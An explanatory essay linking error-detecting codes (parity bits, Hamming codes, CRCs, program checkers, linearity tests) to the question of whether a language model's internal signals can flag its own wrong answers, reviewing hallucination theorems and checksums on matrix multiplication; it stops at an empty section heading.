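# Error-detecting codes and whether a neural network can flag its own wrong answers

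## What an error-detecting code does, and what a counterpart in a neural network would be

An error-detecting code adds redundant symbols to data so that a receiver without the original can detect changes made in transmission. The sender computes these symbols from the data by a fixed rule. The receiver applies the same rule to the data that arrives, and a mismatch with the received symbols proves that an error has occurred. Essentially all communication systems use such codes, as do many computer memories and storage devices.

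A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a body of examples. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Because the text shows so little sign of an error, researchers have looked at the numbers inside the network. If those numbers contained the right kind of redundancy, someone could check it as a receiver checks a message, and flag a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The kind of redundancy needed depends on what error-detecting codes do and how they do it.

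The theory grew out of failures in two relay computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built, which Hamming (1950) described in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*. The computers had 8,900 relays between them and two or three relay failures a day. Self-checking circuits kept these failures from producing undetected errors, but a detected failure often halted a computation, and the machines ran unattended overnight and at weekends. Hamming wanted codes that could locate an error as well as detect it, and he began with the simplest code that detects one.

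### One check bit

A simple error-detecting code adds a check bit, or parity bit, to seven data bits so that the block of eight has an even number of 1s. The data 1011001 contain four 1s, so the check bit is 0 and the sender transmits 10110010. If noise flips the third bit, the receiver gets 10010010, counts three 1s and detects the error. If noise also flips the fifth bit, the receiver gets 10011010, counts four 1s and accepts the block, even though two data bits are wrong. This check detects any odd number of flips but misses any even number.

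How often that happens depends on the noise. Suppose that each bit flips with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A block of S bits then arrives damaged with probability 1 − (1 − 0.01)^S, by the formula in MIT's *Coping with Bit Errors using Error Correction Codes* (2012), a chapter of lecture notes. For eight bits the numbers are:

- no flips: 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.9227
- at least one flip: 1 − 0.9227 ≈ 0.0773
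- exactly two flips: 28 × 0.01² × 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.0026

The 28 is the number of ways to choose two positions out of eight. Four or more flips add less than one in a million. About 7.7% of blocks therefore arrive corrupted and about 0.26% arrive corrupted unnoticed, so roughly one corrupted block in 29 passes the check. About 0.28% of the blocks that pass are wrong, compared with 6.8% of seven-bit blocks sent without a check. The check also rejects some blocks whose data are correct, because in about one rejected block in eight, only the check bit flipped.

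The figure of one in 29 applies only at a flip probability of 0.01. At 0.001 the check misses one corrupted block in 286, and at 0.1 it misses more than a quarter. Longer blocks need proportionally less redundancy, but misses become more common. Hamming considered a block length equal to one over the flip probability, which is 100 bits at a probability of 0.01. About 37% of these blocks arrive intact, and about 18% contain exactly two errors and pass the check.

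### Codewords and distance

A codeword is a string that the rules of a code permit. The even-parity rule permits 128 of the 256 eight-bit strings, so a receiver that gets any other string can tell that an error has occurred. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines an undetected error as one in which the corrupted codeword is itself valid. The receiver then cannot tell from the string that noise has changed it.

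To make such accidents rare, a designer keeps the codewords far apart. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, and the minimum distance d of a code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords. Even parity has d = 2, because changing one data bit forces the check bit to change too. Two rules follow:

- A code with minimum distance d detects every pattern of d − 1 or fewer errors, because so few flips cannot carry one codeword all the way to another.
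- It corrects every pattern of ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ or fewer errors (half of d − 1, rounded down), because the damaged string still lies nearer to the original codeword than to any other, and the receiver can pick the nearest.

A code with a given distance can therefore detect more errors than it can correct, and the designer has to choose how much of each it will do. Hamming pointed out that the same code with d = 5 can correct two errors, correct one and detect up to three, or correct none and detect up to four. A repetition code that sends every bit three times reaches d = 3 but triples the length of the message. Hamming reached the same distance by adding three check bits to every four data bits.

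### The syndrome

That code, usually written Hamming(7,4), places its check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 and its data bits at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even over a different set of four positions. The parity-check matrix H records which positions belong to which check:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
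| Check 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column, read from the bottom up, is its own position number in binary: column 5 reads 101, column 6 reads 110.

Hamming followed one error through this code. The number 12 is 1100 in binary, and adding the check bits gives the codeword 0111100. Noise changes the fifth bit, so the receiver gets 0111000. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, which now hold 0, 1, 0, 0. That is an odd number of 1s, so the check fails and the receiver writes 1. Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, which hold 1, 1, 0, 0. It passes, so the receiver writes 0 to the left of the 1. Check 3 covers positions 4 to 7, which hold 1, 0, 0, 0. It fails, so the receiver writes another 1 on the left. The result is 101, which is 5 in binary, so the receiver flips the fifth bit back to recover the message.

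This three-bit result is the syndrome. In matrix form it is the product of H and the received string, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. MIT's *Linear Block Codes* (2012), the next chapter of the same notes, gives the short derivation of its most useful property. The encoder has chosen the check bits so that Hc = 0 for every codeword c. Let e be the error, a string with a 1 wherever noise has flipped a bit, so that the receiver gets c + e. Then

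H(c + e) = Hc + He = 0 + He = He.

The message c no longer appears, so the syndrome depends only on the error, and the receiver can read it without knowing the message. For example, the codeword 1101001 stands for the number 1. If its fifth bit flips, the receiver gets 1101101, checks 1 and 3 fail, and the syndrome is again 101.

The same equation shows that an error e goes undetected exactly when e is itself a codeword, because the product He is then zero. Of the 127 possible error patterns on seven bits, 15 are codewords, and all 15 involve at least three flips. At a flip probability of 0.01, a receiver who uses the code only for detection misses about one corrupted block in 10,000, compared with one in 29 for the single parity bit.

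A receiver who uses the code for correction gives up part of that protection. Suppose noise flips positions 1 and 4 of 0111100. The syndrome is again 101, since columns 1 and 4 of H add up to column 5. The receiver therefore flips position 5, obtains 1110000, and reads a valid 8 where the sender had sent 12. To fix this, Hamming added an eighth bit that checks the parity of the whole block. It raises the minimum distance to 4, which is enough to correct any single error and still detect any double error.

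### Cyclic redundancy checks

Long messages are usually checked with a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The sender treats the message's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed generator polynomial, and appends the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. A mismatch guarantees that there is an error, but a match makes it only reasonably likely, in the wording of MIT's notes, that the message is correct. The CRC misses errors whose own polynomial is a multiple of the generator.

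Koopman and colleagues explain that when damage is so heavy that the received data is essentially random, the data passes a k-bit check with probability 1/2^k, whichever code the designer chose. Half of such data passes a single parity bit, and an eighth passes Hamming(7,4), which has three check bits. With 32 check bits, the probability is 2.33 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 4.3 billion.

The choice of code matters when only a few bits are flipped. The Ethernet standard's CRC-32 has a minimum distance of at least 4 for messages of up to 91,607 bits, so it detects any three or fewer flipped bits in an ordinary internet packet of about 12,000 bits. A plain checksum of the same size, which adds up the message in 32-bit pieces and sends the sum with it, missed about 1.6% of all two-bit errors in simulations by Koopman and colleagues on 1,024-bit messages. The checksum does worst on messages that mix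 0s and 1s evenly, while the content of the message makes no difference to the CRC's performance.

All these guarantees assume a kind of noise, usually independent random flips, and they can fail badly when that assumption is wrong. The aviation report describes a network protocol that aircraft makers adopted from cars. Its standard specified a minimum distance of 6. But the protocol inserts extra bits into the stream for timing, and two flips in the wrong places can make a timing bit look like a data bit and a data bit look like a timing bit. Everything between them shifts by one place, and the CRC may not detect the error, so the minimum distance in practice was 2.

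Stone and Partridge, in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, found something similar on the internet at large. The sending computer gives each packet a checksum for the whole journey, and each link along the way usually adds its own CRC. According to the paper's conference abstract, 1 packet in 30,000 in two years of traffic records failed the end-to-end checksum, even on links where the CRC should have caught all but 1 error in 4 billion. The arithmetic behind the CRC was sound, but the damage came from many sources that link-level checks do not cover. A CRC covers only the stretch between the device that computes it and the device that recomputes it, so data that were already wrong when a device computed the CRC still receive a valid one.

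A false sentence also passes every check if it is encoded and transmitted without errors. For example, "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1067" would pass, although the battle took place in 1066. The code tests only whether a string is permitted, and the check bits contain no information about whether what it says is true.

### Signals inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to compute new lists from the previous ones. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state, and in many models it has several thousand entries.

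The model uses its last hidden state to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. To turn the logits into probabilities, it exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between the YES and NO logits, called the logit margin, is a natural first measure of how strongly the model prefers one answer. If YES has a logit of 2.0 and NO has 0.5, the margin is 1.5, and YES has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, when only these two tokens are considered. This probability describes the model's preference and may not match how often such answers are correct.

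To look deeper than the logits, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state, here whether the answer is correct. They ask the model many questions with known answers, save a hidden state for each, and label each of the model's answers right or wrong. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, with the weights fitted to those labels. It somewhat resembles a row of H, which is also a fixed weighted sum over positions. But a designer chooses H first and an encoder then makes every message satisfy it, whereas the probe's weights are fitted afterwards to labeled examples.

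With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a linear probe can be fitted to almost any labelling of 4,000 examples, even a random one, so only its performance on examples it was not fitted to is informative.

The common measure of that performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The single parity bit from the earlier example, treated as a detector of corrupted blocks, has an AUROC of about 0.98.

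A parity check returns pass or fail, but a probe returns a graded score, so someone has to choose the threshold below which an answer counts as suspect. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore miss very different shares of wrong answers at the chosen threshold.

### Three conditions for a counterpart

A signal can therefore carry some information about correctness and still be a long way from a check bit. To be a true counterpart it would have to meet three conditions:

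1. Right outputs satisfy a relation fixed in advance.
2. Wrong outputs usually break that relation.
3. The share of wrong outputs that slip through is known, at least for a stated kind of error.

"In advance" means before anyone sees the answer being checked, and the relation should be the same whatever the answer is about. Hamming included this in his definition of the codes, in which the positions each check covers do not depend on the information in the message. In a network, an engineer need not design the relation. Training might produce one, and a researcher might discover it later. But a probe that works on geography and needs new weights for arithmetic relies on a different regularity in each set of questions, so it offers less than a syndrome, which is computed the same way for every message.

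The requirement that right outputs satisfy the relation is easy to overlook because codes always meet it. An undamaged block never fails a parity check. A detector on a neural network will usually flag some right answers too, and a more accurate model has more right answers that can be flagged by mistake. If a model answers 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the detector raises 80 justified alarms and 90 false ones.

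The share of misses is the hardest condition to meet. For a code, it follows from the algebra and an assumption about the noise. For a trained detector, the only method mentioned so far is to count misses on a test set, which is slow. If a detector flagged all 300 wrong answers in a test, that would show with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100, and only for questions like those in the test. Trials are a poor substitute for proof even for designed checks. Koopman and colleagues simulated an aviation checksum for which they had no exact analysis. They found 1,064 undetected three-bit errors in about 10¹² trials on 4,064-bit messages, and none in a similar number of trials on 4,032-bit messages. They thought it very likely that the shorter messages were safe from such errors, but still warned that any reliance on a distance above 2 was suspect.

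An error-detecting code checks whether a string is permitted, which is different from whether it is true. The code protects a message that was right when it entered the encoder, but nobody gives a language model the right answer before it responds to a question. If the model slips in the middle of a long multiplication, the comparison with noise on a line is still fairly good, because the model could have reached the correct result, one step went wrong, and the error might show up as an inconsistency. Checks on calculations also work by finding inconsistencies. If the model learned a false date from its training text and reproduces it faithfully, nothing has been corrupted, and every internal relation that holds for true dates may hold for this one too. The false date might still differ in some way, for instance by having less support from other things the model has learned, but that would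 be an empirical fact about training, and coding theory doesn't guarantee it. A detector's success on arithmetic slips is therefore little guide to how well it will detect learned falsehoods.

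## Theorems on checking a computation and on recognising false answers

A parity bit helps detect errors in a message that should arrive unchanged. A neural network transforms its input, so the check bits of a question cannot be used to check the answer unless a rule converts them into check bits for the answer. Ideally, the rule would compute a result's check bits from those of the operands, without repeating the calculation. Only some operations allow such a rule.

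### Logical operations

The operation AND compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever both have a 1. Two small cases show that parity cannot follow it:

- 10 AND 10 = 10, which has parity 1
- 10 AND 01 = 00, which has parity 0

All the operands have parity 1, so a circuit that received only their parities would get the same input in both cases, yet it would have to produce different outputs. Exclusive-or, which gives a 1 where exactly one operand has a 1, avoids this problem because the parity of the result is always the exclusive-or of the two operands' parities.

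Peterson and Rabin proved in *On Codes for Checking Logical Operations* (1959) that no check is simpler than duplication for any nontrivial logical function of two variables except exclusive-or and its complement. Of the 16 logical functions of two variables, six are trivial because they ignore at least one operand. Excluding exclusive-or and its complement leaves eight, including AND and OR, for which a cleverer check than parity does not help.

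A short argument for AND shows why. Let c(x) be the check symbol of an n-bit string x, and suppose that some rule gives c(a AND b) from c(a) and c(b) alone. Suppose also that the check detects any single flipped bit, so strings that differ in one place have different check symbols. Now suppose two different strings x and y have the same check symbol. At some position one of them, say x, has a 1 and the other has a 0. Let m be the string with a 1 at that position and 0s everywhere else. Then x AND m is m, while y AND m is all zeros. The rule has the same inputs in both cases, so m and the all-zero string must have the same check symbol. But they differ in only one bit, which contradicts the assumption. Every string therefore needs its own check symbol, and 2ⁿ different symbols take n check bits, as many as a full copy of the string.

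The argument assumes that the checking circuit has no access to the data. With access, it can use the fact that the parity of a AND b equals the parity of a, plus that of b, plus that of a OR b, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. But computing a OR b takes as many gates as computing a AND b, so this saves no gates compared with computing a AND b a second time.

Chip designers have followed the same division. Tamir and Sequin (1984), in *Design and Application of Self-Testing Comparators Implemented with MOS PLA's*, assigned Hamming codes to registers and data transfers, arithmetic codes to the arithmetic unit, and duplication to logical operations. Duplication detects an error only if the copies disagree. Tamir and Sequin thought that separately designed copies would almost never fail in the same way at the same time. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, was less hopeful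 about software, where a common programming mistake is likely to appear in both programs. Comparing two identical runs of a neural network can expose a hardware fault, but both runs will reproduce a false date stored in the weights.

### Arithmetic

Remainders survive addition and multiplication, which makes arithmetic much easier to check. If two numbers leave remainders r and s on division by 9, their sum leaves the same remainder as r + s, and their product the same as r × s. The old method of casting out nines relies on this. It is quick because a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. To check 47 × 36 = 1692:

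- 47 gives 4 + 7 = 11, and 1 + 1 = 2
- 36 gives 3 + 6 = 9, which leaves 0
- the product should therefore leave 2 × 0 = 0
- 1692 gives 1 + 6 + 9 + 2 = 18, which leaves 0

The correct product of 47 and 36, 1692, passes the check by casting out nines, but so does 1962, which swaps two of its digits. The wrong answer is too large by 270, or 30 × 9, and the method misses exactly those errors that are multiples of 9. As with a syndrome, the mismatch depends only on the error. Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so casting out nines never catches a swap. Checking remainders on division by 11 catches this error. Both 47 and 36 leave 3, so the product should leave 9. 1692 leaves 9, but 1962 leaves 4.

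In *Automatic Instruction-Level Software-Only Recovery*, Chang, Reis and August built a related check into a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiled program keeps a second copy of each number, multiplied by 3. It can add these copies directly, because 3x + 3y = 3(x + y). A single flipped bit changes a copy by a power of two, so the copy is no longer a multiple of 3. But applying AND or OR to the copies does not generally give 3 times the correct result, and the copy of a large number can overflow. Where either problem arose, the compiler had to use plain copies or leave the program unprotected.

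The researchers then flipped one random bit in a register during each run of a set of test programs:

| Protection | Runs with correct output | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | none |
| Copies multiplied by 3, where possible | 87.7% | 36% |
| Three plain copies with a majority vote | 97.3% | 99% |
| Multiplied copies where possible, plain copies elsewhere | 97.2% | 98% |

The arithmetic code added little overhead where it applied, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared once the compiler also had to cover the rest of the program.

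A neural network also mixes operations that are easy to check with ones that are hard to check. Most of its work is multiplication and addition, so engineers can attach checksums to its matrix multiplications. But between those steps, many networks apply the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, the pairs (3, −1) and (1, 1) both add up to 2, but ReLU turns them into (3, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to 3 and 2. The sum before ReLU therefore doesn't determine the sum after it.

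### Program checkers

A different approach treats the computation as a closed box and checks its answers against each other. Manuel Blum proposed it, and Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed it. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's original definition. A checker receives a program P, an input, and a number k that sets how confident it should be. It may toss coins and run P on other inputs as well, and it has to meet two requirements:

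- If P is right on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P is wrong on the given input, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

When P is right on this input but wrong on others, the definition permits either verdict. BUGGY therefore means that P has a fault somewhere, though its answer on this input may still be right. The definition also allows a useless checker that solves the problem with a correct program and compares the answers. Kompella and Adleman exclude such a checker by requiring the checker's own work to take much less time than solving the problem.

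A standard example, which also appears in a US research grant summary on Grantome, is the problem of deciding whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) are the same apart from the labels on their points. A checker can test a program's answer without solving the problem itself. If the program answers yes and supplies the relabelling, anyone can verify it. If it answers no, the checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first graph. If the two graphs differ, a correct program answers yes whenever the checker picked the first graph and no whenever it picked the second. If they are the same, the shuffled graph gives no clue to which one the checker picked, so the program's reply fits the choice only half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that a false no goes undetected is less than one in a million.

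Kompella and Adleman showed how to check modular exponentiation, the calculation behind RSA encryption. The program computes the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m, and the check uses the identity aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. With a = 3 and m = 7, a correct program gives 5 for 3⁵, 2 for 3² and 3 for 3⁷. The check passes because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. If the program gave 4 for 3⁵, the product would be 8, which leaves 1, and the check would fail. The checker chooses f at random. If the program is right for most exponents, each round exposes a wrong value with probability at least 1/2. The checker first confirms this condition by testing small exponents directly and working up to larger ones. The number of multiplications the checker needs grows with log log b, compared with log b for the best known way to do the calculation. For a 2,048-bit exponent, these logarithms are about 11 and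 2,048, before constant factors.

Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, argued for building such checkers into ordinary software, with random bits prepared in advance to save time. But each checker needs a problem whose answers depend on one another in a known way. The date of a battle is linked to some other facts, such as who reigned at the time, but no identity lets a checker recover it from other dates chosen at random.

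### A table of values as a codeword

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld tested whole functions in this manner. In the simplest case a function f takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. It is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. The linear functions are exactly those that return the parity of some fixed selection of the input bits. For two-bit inputs there are four, and writing out all their values gives four strings:

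| Function | f(00) | f(01) | f(10) | f(11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity of both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two rows differ in exactly two of the four places. The rows are the codewords of a Hadamard code, and Goldreich and Sudan note in *Locally Testable Codes and PCPs of Almost-Linear Length* that testing whether a string belongs to this code amounts to testing whether a function is linear. The code is highly redundant because, with n input bits, each codeword has 2ⁿ entries but encodes only n bits. Any two codewords differ in half of their entries.

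The Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test checks whether a function f is linear by picking x and y at random and accepting if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). A linear function always passes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that if f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, the test rejects it with a probability of at least 2/9 or δ/2, whichever is smaller. For δ = 0.1, that is at least 5% per round. A hundred rounds need only 300 lookups, even if the table of f has billions of entries, and would miss the fault with a probability of at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

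The same redundancy allows correction. To find the right value at x when the table may be wrong there, one picks a random r and computes f(x + r) + f(r). If the table is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs, this gives the right value with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and a majority vote over several choices of r is more reliable.

However, the test checks only that f is linear, so a program that computes the wrong linear function passes every round. If it should return the parity of both bits but always returns the first bit, its table is 0011 instead of 0110, and half of the entries are wrong. This is an undetected error in the strict sense, because the errors have turned one codeword into another.

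To exclude such cases, the tester has to know something about the particular function from a source other than the program. Warmbrand describes the method for a program that should return the remainder of x on division by some number. If that number is 9 and the program returns the remainder of 2x instead, it passes the linearity test. For instance, it gives 8 for x = 4, 5 for x = 7 and 4 for x = 11, and 8 + 5 = 13, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 9. A second test uses the fact that raising x by 1 should raise the remainder by 1, or return it to 0 if it was 8. The faulty program fails this test because its output rises by 2.

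### What a hidden state can know

A check on a language model's hidden states faces a similar limit. The model computes its hidden states from the prompt and the weights, and no further evidence about the world enters on the way. Information theory makes this precise with the data-processing inequality. Let T be the true answer to a question, and let I(T; Z) be the mutual information between T and Z, which measures how far knowing Z reduces uncertainty about T. For a hidden state h,

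I(T; h) ≤ I(T; prompt and weights).

Suppose a person's birthday is 7 March in one possible world and 12 May in another, the training text mentions it in neither, and everything else is the same. The model's weights are then the same in both worlds, and so are its hidden states when someone asks for the date. If the model answers 7 March, it is right in the first world and wrong in the second, but any detector that uses only the hidden states must give the same result in both.

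The inequality has limited practical force because it compares the hidden state with everything an ideal reader with unlimited time could extract from the prompt and the weights. No actual reader can extract all of that. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but they are hard to compute from it, so being given the factors is still extremely useful. Similarly, a model's computation may gather information scattered across billions of weights into a form that a simple probe can read.

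The inequality also gives a reason to look inside the model. The model computes its logits from the last hidden state, so the logits cannot contain more information about the true answer than that state does, and they may well contain less. For example, if the model works out a product in two ways and gets different results, the hidden states might record the disagreement, which could reveal a mistake, while the printed answer shows only one result.

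Documents or search results in the prompt do add evidence, but they also change what an answer can be checked for. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, concludes that in the worst case no internal signal can certify that an answer is true. With outside evidence, a checker can certify that the evidence supports the answer, at least where what follows from the evidence is computable. Karpowicz adds that an answer can be false despite having support, or correct without it.

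### Generating answers and judging them

Researchers often call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links the rate of hallucinations to the difficulty of judging whether a statement is valid. Its theorem concerns base models, which have been trained only to imitate a body of text. In the simplest version, there are no prompts, every plausible string belongs either to a set V of valid strings or to a set E of errors, and the training text contains only strings from V.

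The judging task, called Is-It-Valid, uses an even mix of valid strings from the training distribution and errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

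Here δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's own output that the judge would accept and the share of training text that the judge would accept. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

The proof counts the judge's two kinds of mistakes:

- *Accepting an error.* Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. The fraction of E that the judge accepts is therefore no larger than the probability that the model generates one of these accepted errors.
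- *Rejecting a valid string.* The rejected share of training text equals the rejected share of the model's output, give or take δ. That output consists of errors and valid strings, and the valid strings contribute at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

Each kind of string makes up half of the test mix, so the two fractions add up to twice the misclassification rate. Rearranging the sum gives the theorem.

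The bound can be nearly tight, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a model must give birthdays for people it has no information about, and it gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability is just below it. The judge therefore rejects every date, correctly for the random errors and incorrectly for the true dates, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. Since δ is 0, the version of the theorem with prompts gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The actual rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

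Kalai and colleagues also derived a bound from the training data for arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them. It uses Alan Turing's method of estimating how often the model will meet facts that did not appear in training, which is to take the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. A base model's error rate on questions about arbitrary facts should be at least about that share. If the share is 20%, with 100 million training examples and 364 wrong answers per question, the exact bound is about 18% minus δ, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

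Errors are not inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator can say "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error. Its output does not match the training text, so δ is large. A detector that replaced flagged answers with "I don't know" would make a model more like this program.

The theorem also doesn't give a miss rate for an error detector. The judge in the theorem is tested on errors picked at random from all plausible ones, whereas a detector has to catch the errors the model produced. If a model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 90%, the judge accepts it, because 90% is far above the threshold of 1/364. A model could therefore do very well at Is-It-Valid and still accept most of its own confident mistakes. The judge also uses only the model's output probabilities. A detector with access to the hidden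 states might do better when the relevant fact was in the training data.

### Learning to detect errors from examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied what a detector can learn from examples. Their setup has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector is not told which world it is in. It receives that world's true statements one by one, in any order, and each one eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would output a given statement. At each step it guesses whether all of the model's possible outputs are true. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are always right.

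Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists if and only if a learner could work out from the same examples which world it is in. This old problem, known as language identification in the limit, has no solution for most collections of worlds.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the possible statements are "item 1 exists", "item 2 exists" and so on. In world n only the first n items exist, while in one further world all of them do. The language model asserts every statement, so it is right only in the further world. The detector is first shown "item 1 exists" again and again. This is a valid sequence for world 1, so the detector must eventually guess that the model makes false statements. Once it does, the sequence switches to repeating "item 2 exists". The sequence now fits world 2, so the detector must eventually make the same guess again. If this continues for ever,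 every item appears, so the sequence belongs to the world in which the model is always right, yet the detector has guessed infinitely often that the model makes false statements. This happens because a list of true statements never rules out a missing one, which may appear later.

Karbasi and colleagues use another example, in which the true statements of world i are the multiples of i. This example does not show the difficulty, because the smallest number listed so far eventually equals i, which identifies the world. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

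If the detector also receives false statements, labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable collection of worlds. It checks each statement labelled false to see whether the model would output it. If the model has any false outputs, one of them will eventually appear with its label. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training on errors that experts have labelled, and the result does show that such labels can provide information that true statements cannot. But the procedure in the proof only looks up labelled statements, whereas a trained probe is meant to generalise to statements without labels.

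Both theorems also concern a model's outputs as a whole. A detector can judge a single answer from a list of true statements alone, at least in the formal sense that its verdict is eventually right in every world. It calls the answer false until the answer appears on the list, and true from then on. Nobody could use such a detector, because a user would never know how long to wait, but it shows that the impossibility result does not carry over to flagging one answer at a time. Karbasi and colleagues leave open three questions that are closer to what a practical detector has to do: how many labelled errors a detector needs, whether it can cope with wrong labels, and whether it could detect that the density of false outputs exceeds some threshold.

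### Perfect detection and useful detection

Several papers draw broader conclusions, and Karpowicz reviews some of them. Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that no language model can learn every computable function, so every model errs on some ground truth. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) argued that models cannot detect all their own hallucinations, partly by relating the task to the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no procedure solves this problem in every case.

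These results concern all cases, but a detector can be useful without handling them all. For example, although the halting problem is unsolvable, one can run a program for an hour and report either that it has stopped or that the answer is unknown. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), whom Karpowicz also discusses, showed that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough. The two results are compatible because a model can err on infinitely many questions that hardly anyone asks.

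Karpowicz's own theorems are conditional too. One of them shows that when a question makes a model's components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining their reports can simultaneously be truthful, keep every relevant component involved, give the best answer, and add no confidence beyond what the components supplied. This impossibility result doesn't hold without that competition. The theorems establish excess confidence, but an answer given with too much confidence may still be correct, so they set no lower limit on how many wrong answers a detector must miss.

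Error-detecting codes also miss some errors, but they are useful because undetected errors are rare under realistic noise. The usefulness of a detector for a language model's false answers likewise depends on how often it fails on the questions people ask, and the theorems only loosely constrain that rate.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about birthdays. For 800 of them, the training text gave a date, which the model repeats, but 16 of those dates were wrong. For the other 200, the text gave no date and the model guesses, so about 199 answers are wrong. Suppose also that some internal signal showed only whether the model had been trained on a date for that person. This signal would not prove any answer true, but flagging the 200 guesses would catch about 199 of the 215 wrong answers, or 93%, with about one false alarm. The other 16 would go unflagged because the model learned those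 dates from its training text, just as it learned the correct ones.

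## Checksums and output codes that engineers have built into networks

Engineers can check a matrix multiplication with a literal checksum. A typical layer multiplies a matrix A, with one row per token, by a matrix B of weights to get C = AB. If w is a column of ones, multiplying a matrix by w adds up each of its rows. The row totals of C must equal A(Bw), because (AB)w = A(Bw), and a chip can compute A(Bw) without using C.

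Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8):

- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so Cw = (41, 93).
- Bw = (11, 15), so A(Bw) = (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93).

Suppose a fault turns the 43 into 47. Cw becomes (41, 97) while A(Bw) stays at (41, 93), so the second row is off by 4. The same check on columns gives (66, 72) instead of (62, 72), so the error is in the first column. In general, if the fault adds an error matrix E to C, the row check leaves a difference of Ew. Like a syndrome, this difference depends only on the error. It is zero when the errors in each row cancel, for example if 43 becomes 47 and 50 becomes 46.

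Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published this method in 1984, and engineers call it algorithm-based fault tolerance. It needs far less arithmetic than the duplication that Peterson and Rabin showed to be unavoidable for AND. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while computing A(Bw) takes about 17 million, plus about 34 million additions.

### Silent data corruption

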